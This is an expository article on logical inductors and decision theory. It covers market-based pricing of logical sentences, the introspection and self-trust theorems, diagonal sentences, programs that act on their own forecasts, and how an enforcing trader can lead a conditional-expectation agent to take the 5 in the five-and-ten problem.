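# Self-prediction in logical inductors and the need for randomized exploration

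## Logical inductors and decisions based on them

A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical and computational claims and revises them as it gets more time to compute. The claims can concern anything a formal language can express, including an open conjecture, the output of a program that would take centuries to run, or the algorithm's own probabilities. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defined logical inductors and proved that they exist.

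Claims of that last sort matter for decision theory. An agent that is itself a computer program can use a logical inductor to estimate what would follow from each of its options, and the inductor then has to assign probabilities to the agent's own actions. This causes trouble because the agent can read a forecast of its action and act differently as a result, and because it collects no evidence about options it never takes. The best-known remedy for the lack of evidence is to make the agent take every option occasionally, at moments the inductor cannot predict, though this has drawbacks too.

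### Uncertainty about a known computation

An observer who has read a program's code may still be uncertain about its output. If the input depends on a coin toss that nobody saw, the uncertainty is empirical, and only looking at the coin will resolve it. The uncertainty is logical if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd and the observer has not worked that out. The observer could then settle the question by thinking more, without any further observation.

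Ordinary probability theory cannot represent logical uncertainty. Its laws require that if one claim implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is (a true statement follows from anything), so a reasoner who obeys the laws must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem back at least to I. J. Good in 1950.

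The classic argument for the laws of probability is based on betting, and it has the same weakness. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the agent's own probabilities, that together lose the agent money whatever happens. The *Handout for Phil 4300*, a set of course notes, gives an example in which an agent assigns probability 0.3 to P, 0.4 to Q and 0.6 to "P or Q", although P and Q cannot both be true. A bookie gets the agent to bet at $1 stakes on P, on Q and against "P or Q", and the agent loses 10 cents in every case. The example is meant to show that the probability of "P or Q" should be the sum of the probabilities of P and Q when they are exclusive. But an agent who gives 0.5 to a logical truth is also open to a sure loss, against any bookie who knows that it is a theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that 0.5 may be reasonable for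 someone with no idea whether the claim is a logical truth.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes the logical induction criterion as a weaker form of the "no Dutch book" demand, in which the bookie can do only a limited amount of computation.

### The market

A reasoner's probabilities can be described as prices in a stock market. Each sentence φ of the formal language has a share that is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On day n the reasoner posts a price P_n(φ) between 0 and 1 for each sentence and has to buy or sell at that price. A price of P_n(φ) = 0.75 means that on day n the reasoner thinks φ is 75% likely.

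A deductive process settles the bets. It is a slow procedure that publishes a finite set of sentences each day and never withdraws any. In the standard example, the set for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. A reasoner could wait for the process to settle each question, but a good one predicts the answer sooner.

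A trader is a betting strategy against these prices. Each day it places an order such as "buy 3 shares of φ and sell 2 of ψ", and the quantities may depend on every price up to and including today's. One simple trader compares φ with "not not φ", then buys the cheaper one and sells the other in amounts proportional to the price gap. Traders must be efficient, meaning that they compute their strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. Their orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny price change can't turn a large purchase into a large sale.

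The continuity rule exists because today's prices and the traders' orders depend on each other. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader whose orders could jump would buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any price of 50 cents or more, so no price could balance its orders. A continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. In effect, it distinguishes prices only to finite precision.

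On any given day, a trader's cash and shares can be valued in many ways, one for each assignment of true and false to the sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything the deductive process has published so far. The trader exploits the market if the set of all these values, taken over all days, is bounded below but not above. This means that the trader risks only a bounded amount while its possible profit grows without limit.

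Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the deductive process publishes the sentence, the trader could lose only the finite amount it has spent. After that, each share is worth $1 and the trader gains 50 cents a day, so it exploits the market. A trader can also exploit a market without any of its shares paying out. Suppose "φ or ψ" is provable but neither φ nor ψ is, and the trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents. The shares cost $5 in total, and once "φ or ψ" is published, they are worth at least $10 under every truth assignment that remains possible. If the prices don't change, the trader can repeat this forever.

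Under the logical induction criterion, a market is a logical inductor relative to a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that for every deductive process, some computable market meets the criterion. Each day, their algorithm simulates a larger set of traders, limits each one to a budget, and combines their orders into those of a single giant trader. It then searches for prices at which the giant trader can make almost nothing that day. Because the giant trader's orders depend continuously on prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. The algorithm is extremely slow, and its inventors present it as a theoretical account of reasoning rather than a practical tool.

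### What the criterion guarantees

The guarantees concern sequences of sentences, and each follows from the same kind of argument. If the prices persistently failed to reflect a pattern, some trader could keep profiting from it. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though no general proof of this exists, and takes longer and longer to run as its input grows. The sentence "on input n the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down for each n, even when it is hard to check. A trader could buy that sentence whenever its price on day n is below, say, 0.95, wait for the deductive process to finish the computation, collect at least 5 cents, and repeat. If the price fell below 0.95 infinitely often, this trader would exploit the market. So in a logical inductor the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 1, possibly long before anyone could have run the program on input n.

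Where there is no such pattern, the inductor's prices match frequencies. If the digits of π are hard to predict, its price for "the nth digit of π is a 7" tends to 10% as n grows. The price of any fixed sentence converges over time, and the limiting prices obey the laws of probability.

Two qualifications apply to anything built on a logical inductor. First, the timely guarantees cover only efficiently computable sequences, where some procedure can write out the nth sentence in time polynomial in n, so they don't cover a one-off question. Second, they hold only in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after every price on day 23 is set to zero, because no trader can make more than a finite profit from one bad day. A theorem about an agent that relies on these prices therefore describes how the agent eventually behaves and doesn't determine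 what it does on any particular day.

### Conditional contracts and expectations

To compare options, an agent needs to know what is likely given that it takes each of them. Garrabrant and colleagues define the conditional probability of φ given ψ in nearly the textbook way:

P_n(φ | ψ) = P_n(φ and ψ) / P_n(ψ) if P_n(φ and ψ) < P_n(ψ), and 1 otherwise.

The "otherwise" case caps the conditional probability at 1, which is needed because early prices can be incoherent, and it also covers division by zero. For example, if "φ and ψ" has price 0.12 on day 17 while ψ has price 0.01, the ratio is 12, and the definition replaces it with 1. When ψ has price 0, every φ and its negation both have conditional probability 1. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that this is nonstandard. They adopted it for convenience and justify it by the logical principle that anything follows from a contradiction.

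They also prove that conditioning a logical inductor on a fixed sentence ψ gives prices that form a logical inductor for the original theory with ψ added as an axiom. The theorem does not directly apply to an agent weighing its options, which conditions on a new sentence each day ("today's action is 5"), and often on a false one.

Conditional probabilities have a betting counterpart, the conditional contract: a bet on φ that is void if ψ turns out false. The market doesn't need to offer it separately, since a trader can put one together from ordinary shares. Following the recipe in the *Handout for Phil 4300*, let "φ and ψ" cost 0.20 and let ψ and "not ψ" cost 0.50 each, so that the conditional price of φ given ψ is 0.40. The trader buys one share of "φ and ψ" and 0.4 shares of "not ψ", for 20 cents each. Its net gains in dollars are:

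| What turns out true | One share of "φ and ψ" | 0.4 shares of "not ψ" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ψ and φ | +0.80 | −0.20 | +0.60 |
| ψ but not φ | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| not ψ | −0.20 | +0.20 | 0 |

The total is what a 40-cent bet on φ would bring if ψ is true, and zero if ψ is false. (If the prices of ψ and "not ψ" don't yet add up to 1, the trader can get the same totals by selling 0.4 shares of ψ instead.) The bottom row matters most because, as Sam Eisenstat noted in a comment on Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017), a trader who holds a bad conditional contract loses nothing when the condition fails. Even if the market gives the condition a positive probability, the trader can lose money only if the condition sometimes comes true.

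Payoffs are numbers rather than truths and falsehoods, so the agent also needs expectations. Let X be a quantity between 0 and 1 that some definition provably pins down, such as the output of a program, or "1 if the twin prime conjecture is true and 0 otherwise". The inductor's expectation of X on day n is

E_n(X) = (1/n) × [P_n(X > 0) + P_n(X > 1/n) + … + P_n(X > (n−1)/n)].

On day 10, for example, the formula averages the prices of "X > 0", "X > 0.1" and so on up to "X > 0.9". If the inductor assigns equal probability to X being 0.5 or 1, and none to any other value, the first five sentences have price 1 and the last five have price 0.5. The average is then 0.75, the correct expected value. Because the formula averages prices, its result can't exceed 1. The more obvious method, multiplying each possible value by the price of X lying near it and adding the results, could give a sum above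 1, since an inductor that hasn't yet learned that X has only one value might put high prices on several values at once.

The conditional expectation E_n(X | ψ) uses the same formula, with conditional prices in place of plain ones. If ψ has price exactly 0, the convention about zero prices sets every conditional price in the formula to 1, so the expectation oddly takes its highest possible value, 1.

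### A decision repeated every day

The usual setting for decisions with a logical inductor comes from Garrabrant. The agent is a program that makes one choice a day. On day n the inductor computes its prices, and the agent, which can read any of them, outputs an action A_n, such as 5 or 10. A utility U_n between 0 and 1 measures how good the outcome is. The deductive process later computes and publishes A_n and U_n, which settles the bets; in the simplest version, this happens by day n+1. With U_n = A_n/10, this becomes the five-and-ten problem, in which the agent should take the 10.

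Nothing in this setting is random. The agent's code determines A_n, just as the definition of π determines its digits, so any uncertainty about A_n is logical. Each day's agent is a new computation, so no choice occurs twice, and the inductor can learn only by treating "A_1 = 5", "A_2 = 5" and so on as a sequence with a pattern. The setting repeats the decision because the guarantees don't cover a single choice.

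This setup is also circular. The action A_n depends on the day's prices, which include the price of "A_n = 5", so a sentence about A_n is indirectly a sentence about the inductor's own prices. The definitions are still valid because the inductor is a particular algorithm, and the agent's code can refer to it like any other.

A logical inductor can also predict what someone else's program will do. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) suggests using one for programs that play games against each other, where it would price the sentence "the opponent cooperates" and a proof may take a long time to find. The loop can also appear there if the opponent has access to the prices.

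### Forecasts that the agent can read

No forecaster, including a logical inductor, can correctly predict the actions of every agent. For example, a program could look up the forecast of its own action and do the opposite, taking the 10 if the forecast is 5 and the 5 if the forecast is 10. Any definite forecast of this program's action would be wrong. A faster computer wouldn't help the forecaster, because the program's response to either forecast is already easy to work out, and the program acts only after the forecast is made.

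This is a diagonal argument, in the same family as the liar paradox and Turing's proof that no program can decide which programs halt. Such arguments arise wherever machines reason about machines. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives a version with an oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs. A machine queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs the opposite of the answer. That probability is therefore 0 if the oracle answers yes and 1 if it answers no.

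*Reflective Oracles* (2015) avoids this obstacle by letting the oracle answer at random. If the oracle answers yes with probability one half, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and at that value the rules permit either answer. So the obstacle depends on the forecast being definite. It also depends on the program being able to read the forecast before it acts, since a forecast hidden from the program could be right every day. Programs can read a logical inductor's prices, but the inductor doesn't give definite forecasts for such sentences. It prices them close to the point where they flip between true and false.

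Forecasts can also affect the payoff itself, as in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first published in 1969. In the version in Neal's *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), a person may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A predictor who is usually right has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the person to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the person to take both. Evidential decision theory ranks actions by what one should expect on learning that one has taken them. It recommends taking one box, because people who do so mostly find the million and people who take both mostly don't. With these sums, it recommends one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they cause. It recommends taking both boxes, because their contents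 are already fixed and taking both adds $1,000 either way. Neal argues for taking both boxes in any version that could happen with present technology, and counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) calls a problem "Newcomblike" when an action is evidence about the world beyond what it causes. An agent that compares E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) with E_n(U_n | A_n = 10) and takes the action with the higher value follows the evidential rule, using the inductor's prices as its beliefs.

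## What the inductor can learn about its own beliefs and outputs

The agent reads the day's prices before it acts, so forecasting its action also requires forecasting those prices. "The price of φ on day 50 is above 0.7" is an ordinary sentence of the formal language, and the deductive process will eventually settle it by running the inductor's algorithm up to day 50. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor learns to price most sentences of this kind correctly before the deductive process settles them. The exceptions are sentences where the price is extremely close to the stated threshold. These exceptions matter for decision theory because it is easy to write a program whose every action depends on a price that close to a threshold.

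### Prices on the same day

The Introspection theorem covers an efficiently computable sequence of sentences φ_1, φ_2, … and, for each day n, a range of prices from a_n to b_n. (The ends of the range may themselves depend on market prices, as long as they do so continuously.) Let ψ_n be the sentence "a_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n", which is true when today's price of φ_n lies in today's range. Choose any efficiently computable margins δ_n that shrink to zero. Then there are errors ε_n, also shrinking to zero, such that on every day n:

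- if P_n(φ_n) is inside the range by more than δ_n, then P_n(ψ_n) > 1 − ε_n;
- if P_n(φ_n) is outside the range by at least δ_n, then P_n(ψ_n) < ε_n.

Suppose the range is 0.7 to 0.9 and today's margin is 0.01. The price of ψ_n is close to 1 if φ_n has price 0.8, and close to 0 if φ_n has price 0.6. If φ_n has price 0.705, the theorem puts no constraint on ψ_n. The band around each end of the range where ψ_n's price may be wrong gets narrower as n grows, but it never disappears.

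The theorem holds because traders can also read the price of φ_n. If that price were well inside the range on infinitely many days while the price of ψ_n stayed low on those days, a trader could profit by repeatedly buying ψ_n.

The error band comes from the rule that orders must vary continuously with prices. A trader can't buy a full share at every price of φ_n above 0.7 and nothing at 0.7 or below. It has to phase its order in over some range of prices, which may be very narrow, using what one might call a soft threshold. For a width δ, the soft version of "x > y" is

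Ind_δ(x > y) = 0 if x ≤ y; (x − y)/δ if y < x ≤ y + δ; and 1 if x > y + δ.

With y = 0.7 and δ = 0.01, the trader buys half a share of ψ_n when φ_n costs 0.705, but only a thousandth of a share when φ_n costs 0.70001. If the price of φ_n approaches 0.7 fast enough, the trader's shrinking orders keep its total profit bounded, so it can't force the price of ψ_n up.

A related theorem has no such gap. It concerns the inductor's expectation of its own price, treated as a number:

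P_n(φ_n) ≈ E_n("P_n(φ_n)"),

where ≈ means that the difference tends to zero as n grows. A slight misjudgement of a price changes the expectation only slightly, whereas it can turn "above 0.7" from true to false.

Like the inductor's other timely guarantees, these results apply to sequences. They don't guarantee anything about a particular φ on a particular day, because the inductor may not yet have learned how the sentence about φ's price relates to the price itself.

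Introspection lets the inductor predict many programs that read its prices. For example, if a program outputs "left" whenever the price of some φ_n is above 0.7, the price of "the program outputs left" will be close to 1 on days when the price of φ_n is clearly above 0.7, and close to 0 on days when it is clearly below. A program that reads the inductor's prices is therefore hard for the inductor to predict only if the price it reads stays near the program's threshold.

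### Prices on later days

The theorem called No Expected Net Update concerns the inductor's forecasts of its later prices:

P_n(φ_n) ≈ E_n("P_{f(n)}(φ_n)").

Here f(n) is a day later than n, such as n + 1, 2n or 2^n. The function f must be computable in time polynomial in f(n), which allows it to grow very fast. Today's price equals the price the inductor expects to give on day f(n), up to an error that goes to zero as n grows.

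Ordinary probability theory has a similar rule for evidence. A detective who is certain that tomorrow's evidence will convince her that Miss Scarlet was the murderer should be convinced today. A logical inductor satisfies the rule even though its prices change through further computation, without new observations of the outside world.

Prices can still move a long way under this rule. Suppose φ_n claims that some very distant digit of π is a 7, and the inductor will have computed the digit by day f(n). The later price will be near 1 or near 0. If the inductor gives these outcomes probabilities of 10% and 90%, the expected later price is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, so today's price should also be 0.1. The theorem excludes foreseeable changes, so an inductor can't keep pricing such sentences at 0.1 while expecting to price them at 0.9 later.

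The proof starts with day f(n), when the inductor's expectation of its own current price is already accurate. The Preemptive Learning theorem then extends the result back to day n. Roughly, if a logical inductor eventually prices every sentence in a sequence in a certain way, it learns to price the nth sentence that way by day n.

The Self-Trust theorem concerns what the inductor would conclude from learning a later price. Loosely, given that the later price of φ_n will be above p, today's probability for φ_n is at least p. An inductor may now consider φ_n unlikely, but on the supposition that it will later price φ_n above 95%, it gives φ_n a probability of at least 95%. The exact statement is

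E_n("1(φ_n) · Ind_δn(P_{f(n)}(φ_n) > p_n)") ≳ p_n · E_n("Ind_δn(P_{f(n)}(φ_n) > p_n)"),

where 1(φ_n) is 1 if φ_n is true and 0 if it is false, the widths δ_n are positive, and ≳ means "at least, up to an error that tends to zero". Dividing both sides by the expectation on the right gives the loose version. If that expectation itself tends to zero, because the inductor hardly expects the later price to pass p_n, both sides vanish and the theorem gives no information about the conditional probability.

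The soft threshold in this formula is essential, as Garrabrant and colleagues show with a sentence about its own future price. Let φ_n be the sentence "P_{f(n)}(φ_n) < 0.5", which is true exactly when the inductor will price φ_n below 0.5 on day f(n). Given that the later price will be at least 0.5, φ_n is false, so its conditional probability should be 0, however high the later price is.

A version of Self-Trust with a hard threshold would require the price of "φ_n, and its later price is at least 0.5" to be at least half the price of "φ_n's later price is at least 0.5". The second sentence is the negation of φ_n, and its price tends to 0.5, so the first would need a price of at least about 0.25. But the first is a contradiction that the deductive process can refute for every n, so the inductor learns to price it near 0. The hard version is therefore false, and an inductor that satisfied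 it would be overpricing a contradiction.

The soft version still holds because the later price of φ_n ends up extremely close to 0.5. If p = 0.4 and the width is 0.05, the later price is above 0.45, so the soft threshold equals 1. The theorem then requires only that today's price of φ_n be at least 0.4, and it is about 0.5. If p = 0.5 and the width is the same, the later price exceeds 0.5 by at most a tiny fraction of the width, so both sides of the inequality are close to 0. The inductor gives φ_n a probability near 0 conditional on the later price being exactly 0.5, but about 0.5 conditional on the later price being within some very small distance of 0.5. It trusts its later prices in general but can still recognise that they will be wrong about a sentence like this one.

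### Diagonal sentences

The sentence just used has a simpler version that refers to today's price. Given a rational number p between 0 and 1, let χ_n be, for each day n, a sentence provably equivalent to "P_n(χ_n) < p". Gödel's diagonal lemma, a standard tool of logic for building self-referential sentences, guarantees that such sentences exist. A share of χ_n is worth $1 if its price is below p and nothing otherwise, so no price is exactly right.

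Garrabrant and colleagues prove that P_n(χ_n) tends to p, a theorem they call Paradox Resistance. They derive it from a more general theorem about combinations of sentences whose total value is provably fixed. One can also prove it directly with two traders, a "low buyer" and a "high seller".

Let p be 0.8, and suppose that the price of χ_n fell to 0.75 or lower on infinitely many days. The low buyer's basic order on day n is for Ind_0.05(0.8 > P_n(χ_n)) shares of χ_n, which means a full share at a price of 0.75 or less, part of a share between 0.75 and 0.8, and nothing at 0.8 or above. It buys only when the price is below 0.8, which makes χ_n true, so every share it buys costs less than 80 cents and eventually pays $1.

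The payment may take a long time to arrive, though. Until the deductive process has computed the day-n price precisely enough, it still allows some truth assignments that make χ_n false, and under those the share is worthless. A trader that kept buying in the meantime could have unbounded possible losses, so it wouldn't count as an exploiter. The low buyer therefore never holds more than one unsettled share in total. It reduces its order when it is near this cap, waits for its holdings to settle, and then buys again, so its possible loss never exceeds 80 cents. If the price were low on infinitely many days, the low buyer could always buy again after its holdings settled, and it would earn at least 20 cents a share forever. No efficient trader can do this to a logical inductor, so the price falls to 0.75 or lower on only finitely many days.

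The high seller instead sells χ_n when the price is above 0.8. χ_n is then false, so the seller keeps more than 80 cents a share and never pays out. While a sale is unsettled, the seller risks less than 20 cents a share. If the price reached 0.85 infinitely often, the seller's profits would be unlimited too. Both arguments also work with any smaller distance in place of 0.05, so the price converges to 0.8.

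The argument also shows how quickly the price approaches 0.8. The traders can narrow their soft thresholds to a width of 2^(−n) on day n, because writing down a number that small takes only about n digits. If the price were off by that much infinitely often, one of the two traders would again make unlimited profits. So the price of χ_n is within 2^(−n) of 0.8 on all but finitely many days. If the inductor has reached this stage by day 100, the gap that day is less than 10^(−30), and the truth of χ_100 depends on which side of 0.8 the price falls. The Introspection theorem doesn't help here because the price is always inside the error band.

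Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a friend with a high-precision brain scanner who asks how likely you think it is that, at 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will assign this very claim a probability below 80%. If you grow confident that the claim is true, your probability rises above 80%, which makes the claim false, so you should lower your probability. If you grow confident that the claim is false, you should raise your probability. As 10 a.m. approaches, your probability ends up so near 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will find it below 80%.

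### How often diagonal sentences are true

A price of 0.8 suggests that the sentences should be true about 80% of the time. A trader could profit by buying χ_n every day if it were reliably true more often than that, or by selling it every day if it were reliably true less often. The inductor guarantees something weaker than a frequency that converges to 80%.

The Recurring Unbiasedness theorem concerns the difference between the average price of the first n sentences and the proportion of them that are true. It states that this difference has 0 as a limit point, meaning that it gets arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often. For the diagonal sentences with p = 0.8, the proportion of true ones therefore has 0.8 as a limit point. The proportion need not converge, but if it does, it converges to 0.8. So the sentences can't all be true, or all false, from some day onwards.

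The theorem is this weak because of sequences like one that Garrabrant and colleagues call "clusters". The sequence is divided into blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences and so on. The sentences in a block are either all true or all false, depending on whether some very distant digit of π is even. If such digits are hard to predict, the right price for each late sentence is 50%, and a logical inductor learns to give that price. But each block makes up about 90% of all the sentences up to its end, so the proportion of true sentences is at least 90% after a true block and at most about 10% after a false one. The proportion swings back and forth forever and is close to the 50% price only briefly during each swing.

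Diagonal sentences could behave in the same way. The price of χ_n might be slightly below 0.8 on every day from 1,001 to 10,000. All 9,000 of those sentences would be true, so at least 90% of the sentences up to day 10,000 would be true. A run of false sentences would later have to bring that proportion back towards 80%, and then another long run of true ones could follow.

Such runs don't let traders exploit the market, because settlement takes time. To profit from a run, a trader would have to place many bets on its continuing before the first one settled, and each unsettled bet adds to the trader's possible losses. The guarantee is stronger on a sequence of days spaced widely enough that an efficient procedure can determine whether each χ_n is true before the inductor prices the next one. Garrabrant and colleagues call this condition good feedback. On such a sequence, the average price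 and the frequency of true sentences converge to each other, so the frequency tends to 0.8.

Recurring Unbiasedness also applies to subsets of days, such as the even-numbered days or the days when some other sentence has a high price. The rule that picks the days must be efficient, may depend on market prices only continuously, and must pick infinitely many days. For every such rule, 0.8 is a limit point of the frequency with which χ_n is true on the chosen days, so no such rule can pick days on which χ_n is true 90% of the time in the long run.

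### Programs that act on their own forecast

In 2020, Garrabrant described two short programs that turn diagonal sentences into actions. On day n, the first looks up P_n("A_n = left"), the inductor's price for the sentence saying that the program will output "left". It outputs "left" if this price is below one half and "right" otherwise, so it takes the action that the inductor's prices make less likely. The sentence "A_n = left" is therefore true exactly when its own price is below one half. This makes it a diagonal sentence with p = 0.5, and its price tends to one half.

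The second program replaces one half with a threshold p that the programmer chooses. It outputs "left" if P_n("A_n = left") is below p, and "right" otherwise, and the price of "A_n = left" tends to p. If p is 0.1, the inductor comes to treat each day's output as if it were random, with a one-in-ten chance of "left". An agent can use such a rule to try an action at times the inductor can't predict.

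Both programs behave pseudorandomly but use no random input. The program's code and the inductor's algorithm determine each output, so running the program again for the same day would give the same result. The output looks random only to efficient traders, and therefore to the inductor, because their trades constrain its prices.

An ordinary pseudorandom number generator would be too predictable, because it is fast and a trader on day n has time polynomial in n. If the program took its nth output from such a generator, a trader could run the generator too and buy or sell "A_n = left" accordingly. The inductor would learn to price the sentence correctly, near 1 or near 0, on day n. Distant digits of π would work better only if they are hard to predict, which nobody has proved. The threshold program does not depend on such an assumption. Any efficient method of predicting it well enough to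 beat the price p, with bounded possible losses, would be a trader that exploits the inductor, and the definition of a logical inductor rules out such traders.

Forecasting early doesn't help the inductor predict the program's output, either. By No Expected Net Update, the price on day n of "A_2n = left" is close to the price the inductor expects to give that sentence on day 2n. That later price will be about p, so the price on day n is also about p. The uncertainty ends only after day 2n, once someone has computed that day's price precisely enough to see which side of p it fell on. Anyone with the enormous computing power needed to run the inductor can do this at once.

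The threshold program's outputs also differ from coin tosses. If a coin lands heads one time in ten, the proportion of heads converges to 10% with probability 1, and very long runs are very rare. The program's proportion of "left" need not converge to 10%, which only has to be a limit point, and the program can produce long stretches of a single output. Garrabrant and colleagues mention the alternative of giving the inductor true randomness by adding one random bit to the market each day, but they don't pursue it.

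Philosophers have considered this kind of unpredictability in free agents. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) proposes that if an agent is free to choose between her options, her action can't always be predicted, even with full information about her and her situation and even if she doesn't choose at random. The program that acts contrary to its forecast is unpredictable in this way to any forecaster whose definite forecast it can read. Such a forecaster can still assign a sensible probability to each action, as the logical inductor does.

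### Programs that do what the inductor predicts

Suppose instead that we reverse the first program's rule, so that it outputs "left" if P_n("A_n = left") is at least one half, and "right" otherwise. If the inductor prices "left" at 1, the program outputs "left", and if the inductor prices it at 0, the program outputs "right". Both forecasts are self-fulfilling, so no trader can profit from either.

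The difference between the two programs is easier to see on a graph with the price of "A_n = left" on the horizontal axis and its truth value, 1 or 0, on the vertical axis. A price is accurate where the graph meets the diagonal, where price and truth value are equal. For the program that defies its forecast, the graph drops from 1 to 0 at a price of one half, and it can cross the diagonal only in the middle of the drop. For the obedient program, the graph jumps from 0 to 1 at one half, so it meets the diagonal at prices of 0 and 1 and also crosses it in the jump.

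At that third crossing, the price is so close to one half that traders can't tell which side it is on. Continuity seems to allow this too, but the traders' incentives are the opposite of those for a diagonal sentence. Traders sell a diagonal sentence when its price drifts up and buy when it drifts down, which pushes the price back. With the obedient program, they buy when the price is slightly above one half and sell when it is slightly below, which pushes the price further from one half.

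The logical induction criterion doesn't determine which of the self-confirming prices the inductor gives. One inductor might price "left" at 1 every day, another might price it at 0 every day, and a third might price it at 1 on even days and 0 on odd days. All three would be accurate. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues uses the first suitable prices that its search finds, so the order of the search can decide what the program does, even though that order has nothing to do with the program.

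An inductor can predict a program's actions accurately even when those actions are bad choices. Suppose that "left" earned the program nothing and "right" earned it $1 a day. An inductor that priced "left" at 1 forever would predict the program's choices perfectly, and the program would never earn anything. A programmer who wants good choices therefore has to make the action depend on payoffs as well as on the forecast.

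### Whether a deliberating agent can predict itself

Some philosophers deny that an agent can assign probabilities to the options it is choosing between. Isaac Levi's slogan for this view is "deliberation crowds out prediction", and he and Wolfgang Spohn both defend it with arguments about betting. If someone's probability for a claim is 0.45, they should consider 90 a fair price for a bet that pays 200 if the claim is true. But a bet on one's own action is also a reason to perform the action. *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) reconstructs Spohn's argument with an agent who prefers B to A but would switch to A for a gain of more than 4. She should pay 10 for a bet on A that returns 15, but not 4 for one that returns 6, although the odds are the same. Her willingness to bet depends on the gain and doesn't reveal a probability. *Deliberation Does Crowd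 Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) considers an agent who prefers a to b and can combine either with a bet on a. She should accept the bet at any price up to the full stake, which would make her probability for a equal to 1. She would then be certain that she won't choose b, and Levi holds that an option is available to an agent only if she isn't certain that she won't take it. Only rational options would be available, so rules of rational choice would have nothing to exclude. Levi allows that she might have probabilities for her options that don't set her betting rates, but considers them useless for deliberation.

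Rabinowicz replies that the offer of a bet changes the agent's probability for the action. This makes bets a poor way to measure such probabilities, but it doesn't show that there are none. Such probabilities can also be useful, for instance in deciding which options deserve little thought. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, also rejects Levi's thesis, and points out that gaps in an agent's probabilities would cause problems for the usual formula for conditional probability, which divides by the probability of the condition. James Joyce is another critic, though Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about words, because Joyce counts as beliefs some states that Levi's side would call intentions. The betting arguments have little force against a logical inductor, because the traders who bet on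 A_n don't choose A_n. The agent's program chooses it and places no bets, so it has no reason to pick an action in order to win one. An agent that compares E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) with E_n(U_n | A_n = 10) also needs prices for its own actions, since the inductor's conditional prices are ratios with those prices in the denominator.

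## Choosing by conditional expectation and why it fails

In 2017 Garrabrant wrote down the simplest agent of this kind for the five-and-ten problem. With U_n = A_n/10, taking the 5 earns 0.5 and taking the 10 earns 1. On day n the agent follows this rule:

A_n = 5 if E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10), and A_n = 10 otherwise.

The agent takes the 10 if the two conditional expectations are equal. If both were right, it would compare 0.5 with 1 and take the 10 every day. But Garrabrant showed that there is a logical inductor whose expectations lead the agent to take the 5 every day from some day on.

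### The enforcing trader

Garrabrant changes the traders' budgets in the algorithm that produces a logical inductor, so that an "enforcing trader" starts with most of the wealth. This trader spends it all on conditional contracts, which are void if their condition turns out false, and so pushes E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) to about 0.5 and E_n(U_n | A_n = 10) to about 0. Other traders may bet that U_n would be 1 if A_n = 10, but they have too little money to move the price much.

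A toy market shows why the enforcing trader never runs out of money. Suppose a contract on the 10 costs q dollars, pays U_n dollars, and is void if the agent takes the 5. The enforcing trader stakes all of its $99 selling these contracts, and the other traders stake all of their combined $1 buying them. A buyer risks q dollars per contract and a seller risks 1 − q, so the two sides' orders match when 1/q = 99/(1 − q). This gives a price of 1 cent, at which they trade 100 contracts. The enforcing trader also trades contracts on the 5 whenever their price moves away from 50 cents. The same $99 can back both sets of bets because the agent takes only one action.

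| Day | E_n(U_n given 5) | E_n(U_n given 10) | Action | Contracts on the 5 | Contracts on the 10 | Enforcing trader's wealth afterwards | Other traders' wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 5 | break even | void | $99 | $1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 5 | break even | void | $99 | $1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 5 | break even | void | $99 | $1 |
| 4, if the agent took the 10 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 10 | void | pay $1 each | $0 | $100 |

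On each of the first three days, the buyers get their dollar back and the enforcing trader keeps its $99, so it can place the same bets the next day. Its bets on the 5 are accurate, but its bets on the 10 are badly wrong and never tested.

The last row is hypothetical, because the agent's rule selects the 5 on day 4 as well. If the agent took the 10 just once, the enforcing trader would have to pay $100 on contracts it had sold for $1, and would lose everything. The other traders would then set the price of contracts on the 10, presumably near $1. The agent would take the 10 on day 5, and each time it took the 10 after that, the result would confirm the new price. An enforcing trader that staked only part of its wealth each day could survive the agent taking the 10 a few times, but it would lose money each time.

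This market still satisfies the logical induction criterion. The traders who buy contracts on the 10 are right about what taking it would yield, but they can't exploit the market because they never collect. The inductor also correctly learns to price "A_n = 5" near 1, and all its forecasts of things that actually happen are good.

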